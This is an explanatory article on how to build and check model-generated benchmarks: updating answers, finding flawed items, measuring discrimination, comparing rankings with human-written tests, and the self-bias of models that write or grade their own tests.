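The query also returns the relevant date, so the grader can check any date the model gives in its explanation. On average, models gave a correct answer with a wrong date in 21.7% of cases, errors that a grader would have missed if it checked only the name.

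With this method, about one question in twelve would still not match its answer without further checks, because GPT-4o translated only 91.5% of the queries correctly. The rule about columns guarantees one name at each moment, but a condition covering a long period can have several right answers. For example, many presidents left office before September 2000. The database also has to be correct and up to date, so people have to maintain it instead of the items.

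### Expiry dates and regular updates

An item can also have an expiry date, after which it stays out of the test until someone has checked the answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of changing in a year, checking every six months keeps the expected share of outdated items at or below about 1%. For a question about who holds a fixed-term office, the expiry date can be the end of the term. Sudden changes are harder to plan for. For example, Vietnam's parliament approved the new provinces only 19 days before they came into effect.

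If answers change every day, a program has to update them. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find financial data on the web. Each item contains a fixed question, a program that fetches the answer from a professional data service, and a rule for comparing responses with that answer. It also records how often the answer should change, from daily to never. The program runs every day and saves a dated reference answer.

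LiveSearch, unlike ListQA, bans absolute dates from its questions. A typical question asks for a company's share price at the close of the latest trading day, and the agent receives today's date separately. Over three days in September 2026, the answers to 76 of 109 questions changed at least once. Answers copied from the day before were wrong for 66 questions one day and 68 the next, so memorising published answers is of little use.

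Even the word "latest" needs a definition. The latest trading session for a rarely traded stock may have been several days ago. Some agents reported figures for a more recent day when nobody had traded the stock, and the grader marked them wrong.

Daily updates also make scores harder to compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September and got 57 right each time, but 11 answers went from correct to wrong and 11 from wrong to correct. Six of the 11 new errors were on questions whose reference answers had not changed, so some of the change came from variation between runs. Wang and colleagues therefore compare models only on the same questions and against reference answers from the same date.

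Programs can update answers cheaply only if a reliable data source exists. RealTimeQA, which relied on people to select questions from weekly news, has stopped updating because of the cost, according to Kim, Wang and colleagues. LiveSearch doesn't need people to select questions. However, outside researchers can only check its saved answers, not produce new ones, because they can't freely use its data service.

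Some tests replace old questions instead of updating their answers. This brings in recent facts but may also make the test easier or harder. A model that scores 70% on last year's questions and 65% on this year's has not necessarily become worse. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends keeping one fixed set of questions for comparisons over time, putting new questions in a second set, and reporting a score for each. Questions in the fixed set still need to specify a date or ask about permanent facts, or their reference answers will become outdated.

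## How are flawed questions found before the test is used?

Many generated items are faulty from the start because the model that wrote them recorded a wrong answer, left out a condition or omitted the answer options. People can read only a sample of a test with thousands of items, so programs and other models have to do most of the checking.

### Four flaws and how to catch them

| Flaw | Example | Suitable check |
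|---|---|---|
| broken format | an option ends with the word "CORRECT" | fixed rules that a program applies |
| wrong reference answer | the stored answer is 0.5, but the solutions are 4 and −4 | a model solves the item without seeing the stored answer |
| ambiguity | the answer depends on a convention that the question leaves out | several models solve the item, or an expert reads it |
| unsolvable item | none of the options is right | a model reviews the whole item, or an expert reads it |

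Format checks should come first because they take almost no effort. Zheng and colleagues require every item to have the same fields, the answer to a multiple-choice item with one right option to be a single letter, and the explanation to have at least ten characters. A program can also look for duplicates, empty fields and hints left in the options. But an item can pass all these checks and still have a wrong answer.

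Ambiguity is harder to spot, especially in technical subjects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the lowest energy of a quantum magnet. The question gave the strength of the interactions but not the formula in which that strength appears. Physicists write this formula in two ways, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert fixed the question by writing out the formula.

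Factual questions are checked against sources. *YourBench* checks whether the quoted evidence appears in the source document, and Haas and colleagues compared several web sources when they cleaned up SimpleQA. Answers to questions that need reasoning can't be looked up this way, so a model has to solve those questions again.

### Solving the item again

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a system that writes multiple-choice items from a short description of what to test. The writer model, GPT-4o mini by default, checks each part of an item as it writes and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers the finished question several times without using the stored answer. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and keeps the more convincing answer.

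Another model, Qwen-Plus, rated the soundness of the mathematics items on a scale where human-written problems score 1. These two checks raised the rating from 0.62 to 1.02, and later steps that made the items harder lowered it to 0.93. The checks also reduced the answering models' average error rate on the hardest fifth of the items from 63% to 52%, probably because wrong reference answers had made some of these items look difficult.

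Yuan and colleagues read 80 finished items and still found six (7.5%) with flaws. Three had wrong reference answers and three had no correct option. The model reviewer flagged five of the 80 items, including only three of the six flawed ones.

Model reviewers can also underrate hard questions. When Qwen-Plus rated problems from MATH, all of which Yuan and colleagues assumed to be sound, it tended to give harder problems lower marks. Its analyses of harder problems were longer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Once the researchers controlled for the length of the analysis, difficulty no longer had a significant effect on the marks.

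*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematics questions for Vietnam's final school year and accepts a draft only after it passes the same check three times in a row. A failed check sends the draft back for repair and resets the count. One question asked where a curve has a slope of −3, and the stored answer was 0.5. The checker found that the slope is −3 at both *x* = 4 and *x* = −4. The next draft stored −4, and the checker rejected it because 4 was also correct. The third repair added the condition *x* < 0, which left only one answer.

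The same model wrote, checked and repaired each item. With either of two models, the system accepted drafts for 47 of 50 requests (94%). Teachers reviewed 83 of the items without knowing which model had written them and passed only about 56%. They judged about 95% to be mathematically correct, so most of the rejected items failed on clarity or level of difficulty. Unclear wording is a problem in a benchmark, though a mismatch with the school curriculum matters little. The teachers' most common complaint was an invalid problem statement, which accounted for 14 of their 32 error flags. Only two flags were for wrong answers.

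Three checks by the same model catch fewer flaws than one might expect. If the model misses a flaw 30% of the time and its mistakes are independent, all three checks will miss the flaw only 2.7% of the time. But if the model misses the flaw because it misunderstands the mathematics, it will probably miss it every time.

A *solver panel*, in which several models attempt each new question, makes shared mistakes less likely, and the pattern of answers can suggest what is wrong. If strong models from different companies all give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer, the reference is probably wrong. If they split between two answers, the question may allow both. Widely scattered answers suggest that the question is either very hard or missing a condition.

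### BenchBench

Zheng and colleagues built BenchBench to find out which models write good tests. First, a program and language models extract a *domain card* from an existing test, which is a structured summary of the test's topics, typical terms, and requirements for language and images. The writer model then receives parts of the card and snippets of existing questions, with an instruction not to copy them.

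The prompt also sets quotas for topics, formats and five levels of difficulty, from simple recall to long chains of reasoning. Another quota covers "adversarial" items, which target likely weaknesses of the answering models. After each batch, a program counts what is missing and requests more items. The finished items formed nine tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's beliefs. Some tests were in Chinese, and some were based on material with images.

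A panel then answered the items. Programs graded the responses they could, and a language model graded the rest. For some items, another model reviewed the question, the options, the reference answer and a sample of the panel's answers, then labelled the item as clean, badly posed, ambiguous or wrongly answered.

The share of items that the filters rejected depended heavily on format. They rejected 6% of multiple-choice items with one right option, 15% of open-ended items, 20% of multiple-choice items with several right options, and 24% of items that required a structured answer such as a table. The filters removed some items only because they couldn't be graded, so the higher rate for open-ended items doesn't necessarily mean that they were worse questions.

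### Difficulty and discrimination

BenchBench also measures how useful the surviving items are. An item's *difficulty*, *p*, is the share of answering models that get it right, so a high value means an easy item. Its *discrimination* is how strongly success on the item goes with success on the rest of the test. The usual measure is the correlation

*r* = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

*M*₁ is the average score on the other items among models that got this item right, *M*₀ is the average among models that got it wrong, and *s* is the standard deviation of all these scores. Here is an example with five models and two items:

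| Model | Score on the other items | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | wrong |
| B | 80% | right | wrong |
| C | 70% | right | right |
| D | 60% | wrong | right |
| E | 50% | wrong | right |

Three of the five models get each item right, so *p* is 0.6 for both. For item 1, *M*₁ is 80, *M*₀ is 55 and *s* is 14.1, which gives a discrimination of 0.87. For item 2, *M*₁ is 60 and *M*₀ is 85, so the discrimination is −0.87. The items look equally difficult, but the best models fail item 2. A wrong reference answer can cause this pattern, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong.

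Negative discrimination is a reason to read an item, but it doesn't prove that the item is flawed. With a panel of ten models, the standard error of an item's discrimination is roughly 0.3, so a sound item can easily have a negative value by chance. If every model gets an item right, its discrimination is undefined.

Averages over many items are more reliable. These are the results for the six main writer models:

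| Writer model | Items rejected | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

Models with more rejected items tended to write items with weaker discrimination, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many apparently hard tests are hard because their items are ambiguous or invalid. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six models. With so few, one this strong would arise by chance about one time in five, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation shrinks to about −0.15.

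The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Qwen3-Next has the lowest average discrimination in the table but the highest on the Chinese computer science test. The filters rejected 24% of Llama 4 Maverick's items on that test and only 6% on the English version. A writer model therefore needs to be tried in the language and subject it will write in.

Models' skill at answering questions was only modestly correlated with their skill at writing them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37. At most eight models did both, so the true correlation could be much stronger or absent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, fast versions. Other projects are also called BenchBench, including one from 2024 that measures how well existing benchmarks agree with one another.

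Two people also checked a sample of 150 items, and both completed their ratings for 146. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%), but with a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 8%. The two raters gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, mainly because they considered nearly all of them sound. That figure implies four disagreements, so they agreed on only one of the five flagged items. Their ratings of ambiguity agreed less often than chance would predict. A small human audit can show that a test is not full of serious errors, but it is a poor standard for judging the automatic filters.

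### Keeping only the questions that models miss

Test makers who want a difficult test may keep only the items that a strong model gets wrong, but this also selects items with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have wrong reference answers and that a model solves 90% of the 950 sound ones. It gets 95 sound items wrong. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 flawed items, because it seldom gives the same wrong answer as the reference. The filter keeps about 145 items, about a third of them flawed, compared with 5% of the original set.

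If *f* is the share of flawed items and *p* is now the model's accuracy on sound ones, the flawed share of the kept set is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)).

The flawed share of the kept set grows as models improve. A model that solves 98% of the sound items misses only 19 of them, so 50 of the 69 kept items, or 72%, are flawed.

Something similar has happened to tests written by people, such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions in this way. Ansari and colleagues, a team of physicists and AI researchers mainly at Yale University, took 202 of its physics questions and examined the 98 on which GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong in every attempt. They found that 86 of these questions were flawed, the grader had rejected correct answers to four, and the model had made a real mistake on only eight.

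Across six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to flawed items, 95 to graders and 19 to the model. They could not count grader errors for two of the tests.

After the physicists removed the 86 flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%. This score may be somewhat too high, because the physicists examined only questions on which the model had been marked wrong. If the model had given the same wrong answer as the reference, the question stayed in the test and the answer still counted as correct.

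A strong model's answers can also reveal mistakes in experts' own solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched each corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

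After the final runs, an automated analysis found two more problems that did not fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept the models' choices. Astra missed only one problem, and no model solved it. The problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Some test makers would call it flawed because the solution relies partly on a play on the terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers also have to interpret imprecise data.

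### Keeping only the questions that models answer correctly

The opposite filter keeps an item only if a solver's answer agrees with the reference answer. In the same example of 1,000 items, the solver agrees on 855 of the 950 sound ones. Suppose it also makes the same mistake as the writer model on 20 of the 50 flawed items, which is quite possible if one model does both jobs. The filter then keeps 875 items, of which only 2.3% are flawed.

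However, the filter also removes the 95 sound items that the solver found too hard, which are the most likely to separate the best models. The 20 flawed items that remain are hard to detect because they have passed every check so far, and any model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

BenchBench may show this loss of hard items. Its filters rejected 20% of the items that the writer models had labeled hardest and 4% of those labeled easiest. They also rejected 19% of adversarial items and 8% of standard ones. Writer models probably do make more mistakes on hard questions, but the reviewer may also have rejected some sound questions because it could not solve them. The published counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

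A better use of disagreement is to choose which items people read. In the example, the solver disagrees with the reference answer on 125 items, the 95 hard ones and 30 flawed ones. An expert who reads these 125 can repair or remove the flawed items and keep the rest, with an eighth of the work of reading the whole test. The expert still needs to read a random sample of the other 875 items, because that is the only way to find mistakes that the models share. If the expert reads 100 of them and finds no flaws, the true rate of flaws among the 875 is probably below 3%.

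### What crowdworkers missed

Model-written questions can do well in human checks and still have obvious faults, as a well-known early set shows. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write questions about a model's own tendencies, such as whether it seeks power. These questions have no right answer in the usual sense, so the reference answer is the option that shows the tendency. If the reference answer is wrong, a harmless model can look dangerous. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the reference answers.

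*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) is a later audit of 24,500 of the questions, about a third of them written by people, on 16 topics. Some model-written options contained hints such as "(CORRECT)" or "(PICK THIS)". Some entries had options but no question, and some questions appeared ten or more times. The labels for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were completely inverted.

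Simple format rules would have caught the hints, missing questions and duplicates. The inverted labels are harder to reconcile with the crowdworkers' verdicts, because anyone checking them should have disagreed with nearly every one. The labels may have been inverted after that check, in which case the published files needed a second check.

Such errors can reverse a result. Claude 3 Haiku chose the answer labelled power-seeking on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Inverted labels could produce a gap this large, since a model that chose the power-seeking answer 12% of the time would then score 88%.

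A model reviewer also missed the problem. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of each question from 1 to 10 and gave the model-written questions a higher average (8.1) than the human-written ones (7.2). A reviewer that reads one question at a time can't notice duplicates, and a few serious faults have little effect on an average.

The audit also included a more direct test, in which a model answered the questions first as the most power-seeking system imaginable and then as the least. If the labels are right and the questions are clear, the model should score close to 100% the first time and close to 0% the second. Inverted labels would reverse the two scores. This test works only for questions about tendencies, because instructing a model to answer correctly doesn't give it facts it hasn't learned.

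### How much do the remaining flaws matter?

No combination of checks removes every flaw, so test makers also need to know whether the remaining ones could change a comparison. Yuan and colleagues derive a formula for this. Suppose that a share *K* of a test's *N* items is flawed and that models A and B have observed accuracies *a* and *b*, with A ahead. If both models score equally well on the flawed items, the difference between their accuracies on the sound items is

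(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *K*).

The flawed items therefore shrink the gap without changing which model leads. Chance can still change the order. The probability that A is really better is approximately Φ(*z*), the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*, where

*z* = (*a* − *b*)√*N* / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)).

The 2025 version of the paper prints 1 − Φ(*z*), evidently by mistake, since that would give a clear leader a low probability of being better.

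For example, if A scores 70% and B scores 65% on 500 items, *z* is 1.69 and the probability is about 95%. If 7.5% of the items are flawed, the estimated gap on the sound items is 5.4 points instead of 5. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, although both answer the same items. If they tend to get the same items wrong, the true probability is higher.

Flawed items make a true gap harder to detect, even though *K* does not appear in the formula for *z*. If 20% of the items are flawed, a true gap of five points is measured as four, and the test needs roughly 56% more items to detect it with the same confidence.

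The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that both models score equally on the flawed items. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and that A is right on 80% of the sound items and B on 78%. If A gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 10% of the flawed items and B on 60%, A scores 76.5% and B scores 77.1%. The weaker model ranks higher, and a longer test would not correct the order. B could easily have this advantage if it wrote the test itself or was trained on much the same data as the model that did.

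## Do generated tests rank models as human-written tests do?

To check a generated test as a whole, researchers usually give the same models a human-written test of the same subject and compare the results. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation, assuming no ties, is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line when plotted against each other. A generated test can be much harder than the human-written test and still correlate perfectly with it by either measure.

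A third measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages τ between one test and others in the same field, and counts an average above 0.7 as high. At τ = 0.7, two tests agree on 85% of pairs, about as often as Pombal and colleagues' English test agreed with users' votes. Human-written tests don't agree perfectly with each other, so a good generated test can have a τ below 1.

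### A perfect correlation over eight models

Shashidhar and colleagues used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to generate new multiple-choice questions for seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy, virology and international law. This cost less than $15 in total. Average scores on the original and new questions ranked eight models from 2023 and 2024 in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00), and the correlation between the scores was 0.96. The averages below come from the published scores for each subject.

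| Model | Original MMLU | Generated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

Two unrelated tests would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of ranking eight models in the same order, so the copy clearly measures something that MMLU also measures. But these models differ so widely in ability that almost any sensible test would rank Qwen2.5 72B above Llama 2 7B.

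The result is much weaker evidence about models of similar ability. On the copy, the models in second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of one another, and each average has a standard error of about one point, so another set of generated questions could easily have changed their order. Even if the order of these three had been reversed, the rank correlation would still have been 0.90.

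When Shashidhar and colleagues compared the 56 individual scores (eight models in seven subjects) instead of the averages, the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.30, largely because the subjects changed in difficulty. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 91% to 52% in social science but rose from 56% to 65% in virology. Within social science, the rank correlation was still 0.88. The generated version is more useful for comparing models than for showing which subjects a model knows best.

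A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the questions are sound, because flaws that affect all models about equally don't change the ranking. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the copy, compared with 80% to 92% on the original. Shashidhar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to harder questions, but wrong reference answers would also lower scores and bring them closer together. Chandak and colleagues found that a small trained model reached 61% on the copy when given only the answer options, which suggests that the options give away some of the answers.

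### More datasets, and questions without options

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) compared generated and human-written questions on a larger scale. They took 100 passages from each of 12 existing question sets and had language models write new questions about the passages. For multiple-choice questions pooled from five writer models, the rank correlation with the existing questions was 0.91 and the accuracy correlation was 0.74.

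The rank correlation compares 13 models by their averages over all the sets. The accuracy correlation compares each model's score on each set, so it corresponds to the MMLU experiment's score correlation of 0.38 over the 56 individual results, not the 0.96 for the averages.

Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the existing human-written questions before the models answered them, because many made sense only alongside the passage. It also added wrong options, which most of the questions lacked. The multiple-choice test that Llama 4 Maverick wrote on its own agreed best with this rewritten human test, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Its rewriting may have contributed to that agreement, although Majurski and Matuszek report that the results changed little when other models did the rewriting.

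The rank correlation depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. It was 0.25 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for GPT-4.1, so more capable writers did not always do better. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the accuracy correlation for its questions was 0.28.

Without answer options, the pooled questions had a rank correlation of only 0.61. Rank agreement was lower without options for all but the three smallest of the 13 writer models. With 13 answering models, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the 0.91 in the paper's abstract applies only to multiple choice, so a test maker who drops the options, as advised earlier, shouldn't rely on it.

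Majurski and Matuszek also generated questions from textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro. Models' results on the generated questions and on MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.83 and an accuracy correlation of 0.78, even though Majurski and Matuszek had not matched the topics. They read 120 of the questions and judged 111 to be completely correct. One faulty question asked for an equation whose only apparent solution is invalid, but stored just one of the many possible answers. Majurski and Matuszek do not consider their method ready for testing the very best models, where differences are small and a few faulty questions matter most.

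Other comparisons found less agreement. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) ranked five language models that answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. For several combinations of dataset and scoring method, τ between the generated and human-written tests was low or negative. This also happened with scoring methods that use no reference answer, so differences in the reference answers can't be the only cause. However, five models form only ten pairs, so each pair that changes order lowers τ by 0.2. In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues also found that generated tests preserved a reference ranking much better in some subjects and languages than in others.

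### How much does a model gain from writing the test?

Even a test that ranks most models correctly may favour the model that wrote it. This advantage, compared with the model's standing on other tests, is its *self-bias*. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured it with relative scores, because raw scores also depend on how hard a test is. A model's relative score is its own score divided by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is then

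relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test.

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests. A model that scores 60% on the human-written test and 66% on the one it wrote has relative scores of 1.0 and 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1.

Seven models wrote tests with BenchMaker, which solves each new item again before accepting it. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, with MATH as the human-written test, and 0.058 in language understanding, with MMLU-Pro as the human-written test.

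Some of the models had probably seen these human-written tests during training. A statistical check flagged two of the seven for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro. Having seen a test raises a model's score on it, which hides the model's self-bias and makes the other models look more favoured than they are. The averages avoid this problem because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human-written test average exactly 1, whichever of them had seen it.

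To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the human-written test at a time:

| Possible source | What the modified test contained | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong reference answers | human questions with the model's answers | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| choice of topics | the model's questions, with wording and answers by o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
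| writing style | human questions in the model's wording, with human answers | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

Wrong reference answers contributed about 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are approximate. The effects must overlap, because their sum exceeds the total self-bias by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. The figures for topics also depend on o3-mini, which replaced the human annotators that the definition requires.

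There is a simple mathematical reason why a model benefits from its own reference answers. Let *pᵢ*(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. On average over *T* models, the probability of matching one's own stored answer exceeds the probability of matching that of a randomly chosen model in the group by

(1/2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_*y* (*pᵢ*(*y*) − *pⱼ*(*y*))².

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities. For example, one model might answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while another does the reverse. Each would then match its own stored answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) but the other's only 32% of the time.

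Suppose a model writes a 100-item test and stores wrong answers for 10 of the items. When it takes the test, it repeats eight of those wrong answers and gives different wrong answers to the other two. A second model answers all ten correctly. Both models answer 72 of the other 90 items correctly.

| | Writer model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 sound items | 72 | 72 |
| Truly right on the 10 faulty items | 0 | 10 |
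| Marked right on the 10 faulty items | 8 | 0 |
| True score | 72 | 82 |
| Score on the test | 80 | 72 |

The writer model gains eight marks and the rival loses ten, so a rival that is ten points better appears eight points worse. An error rate of 10% is plausible. When o3-mini checked the tests that the seven models wrote, it judged about 12% of the reference answers to be wrong.

### When the writer also grades

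Grading had little effect on these results because the items were multiple-choice. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tests that one model both writes and grades. They adapted their prompts from *Zero-shot Benchmarking*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The table shows the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is best.

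| Model that wrote and graded the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each of the three models ranked first on its own test. Only one can be the best translator, so at least two of the tests ranked the wrong model first.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two. A negative value means the model favours itself. They also measured the bias from writing and grading separately, using an independent translation metric as the grader to isolate writing and human-written source texts to isolate grading.

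| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| grading only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The paper concludes that the two biases compound. For all three models, writing and grading together produced more bias than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced more bias than the two together, so the effects don't simply add up. The comparison is imperfect because the grading-only experiment used different texts, but it still suggests that grading is the larger problem.

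Writing the texts helps a model because it handles its own habits better than its rivals do. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated a four-word sequence at least ten times, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One Aymara text about mobile phones ends with one word repeated dozens of times. Gemini's translation leaves out the repetition and ends with a normal phrase about "various other activities". A model that also writes a reference translation tends to produce texts that it can translate well. Writing the reference too improved Gemini's score on its own Bemba texts from 8.5 to 2.7, where lower is better.

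Self-bias depends heavily on the language. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In Chinese-to-English translation, nearly all the grades were close to the maximum, which left little room for bias.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade chatbot prompts. In English and Korean, self-bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. The paper's description of self-bias in English and Korean as near zero therefore doesn't fit GPT-4.1, and testing in a widely used language doesn't guarantee a fair test.

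With only three models, the "consensus" about each one comes from the other two, which have biases of their own. No human ranked the translations in this experiment. But the three models agreed on the order of three weaker ones, ranking Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Using a strong model to compare much weaker ones is therefore safer than using it to compare itself with its closest competitors.

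### Why BenchBench found smaller effects

Zheng and colleagues found mostly modest differences when they compared how accurately each model family, such as all the GPT models, answered items written by its own models and items written by other families. On the English computer science test, six of the eight families did slightly better on their own items, with GPT models showing the largest advantage, 2.6 percentage points. Qwen models did 3.1 points worse on their own items, and Claude models did 9.1 points worse.

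These gaps partly reflect how hard each family's items were, not only self-bias. The panel scored about 1.5 points higher on GPT-5 mini's items than on the other writers', which could explain more than half of GPT's advantage. Claude's items were about three points harder than average for the panel, which explains only part of its deficit. The relative scores that Yuan and colleagues used would have corrected for these differences in difficulty.

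Differences in grading probably explain much of the contrast with the translation experiment. In BenchBench, fixed rules graded most of the responses, and a model that had written none of the items graded the rest, so the models that wrote the items could not favour their own responses. The tasks also differed, and a model's peculiarities have less room to show in short exam questions in English and Chinese than in whole texts in Bemba.

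Yuan and colleagues found a clear self-bias even though they also used objective grading, so filtering more likely explains BenchBench's different result. BenchBench's filters removed items whose reference answers looked wrong, and human checkers found few fatal flaws. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a writer model can gain at most three percentage points by repeating its own errors. Comparing model families also dilutes the effect, since GPT-4.1 mini may not repeat the errors of GPT-5 mini. No study has varied grading, filtering and task one at a time, so how much each matters remains uncertain.

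### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to keep the model that wrote the test from grading the answers. In the translation experiment, using an independent metric for grading reduced self-bias by about half for Gemini and by 83% for Claude, but by only 19% for GPT-4.1.

Xu and colleagues also tried selecting the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. With independent grading, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.20 on these texts, compared with −0.30 on the 50 most repetitive ones. When GPT-4.1 did the grading itself, using the more varied texts made almost no difference (−0.27 against −0.28).

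For questions with one right answer, Yuan and colleagues combined several remedies:

- Each writer model merges the lists of topics that all the writers propose, then writes its items from the merged list.
- A randomly chosen writer rewords each question, which is called cross-paraphrasing.
- All the writers answer each question, and the original writer uses their answers and reasoning to reconsider its reference answer.
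- The final test pools items from all the writers and takes more of them from writers whose tests agree better with the pool.

The table adds these steps in turn. The correlation is between the reference models' scores on the generated and human-written tests.

| Method | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
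| with shared topics, rewording and answer checks | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

Averaged over three subjects and two methods of writing items, the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833 and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Equal pooling accounted for most of the increase in correlation. If seven models contribute equally, each writes a seventh of the test, so its advantage should be about a seventh of what it would be if it wrote the whole test. The measured self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven. Of the other steps, checking the reference answers raised the correlation most, as one would expect if wrong answers are the main source of self-bias.

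The system first calculates each model's average score over all the generated tests. It then measures how strongly the scores on each writer's test correlate with these averages, gives more weight to the tests that correlate better, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. This assumes that the majority of writers are roughly right. If most of them share a misconception, a writer that avoids it could lose weight for being correct. Weighting also had a modest benefit over equal pooling, so equal pooling is reasonable for a test maker who wants a simpler procedure.

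The errors that cause self-bias remain after the bias is removed. Even after the other writers' answers were taken into account, o3-mini judged about 11% of the reference answers to be wrong, down from 12%. Pooling spreads these errors over many writers, so no single model benefits much, but a model still loses marks for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong.

*League of LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which models evaluate one another instead of taking a fixed test. Its mathematics ranking had rank correlations of 0.74 with MATH-500 and 0.71 with AIME 2024, a test based on a mathematics competition. For programming, the correlations with two established tests were 0.81 and 0.93. These results are encouraging, but agreement with an older test is an imperfect standard if some of the models saw that test during training.

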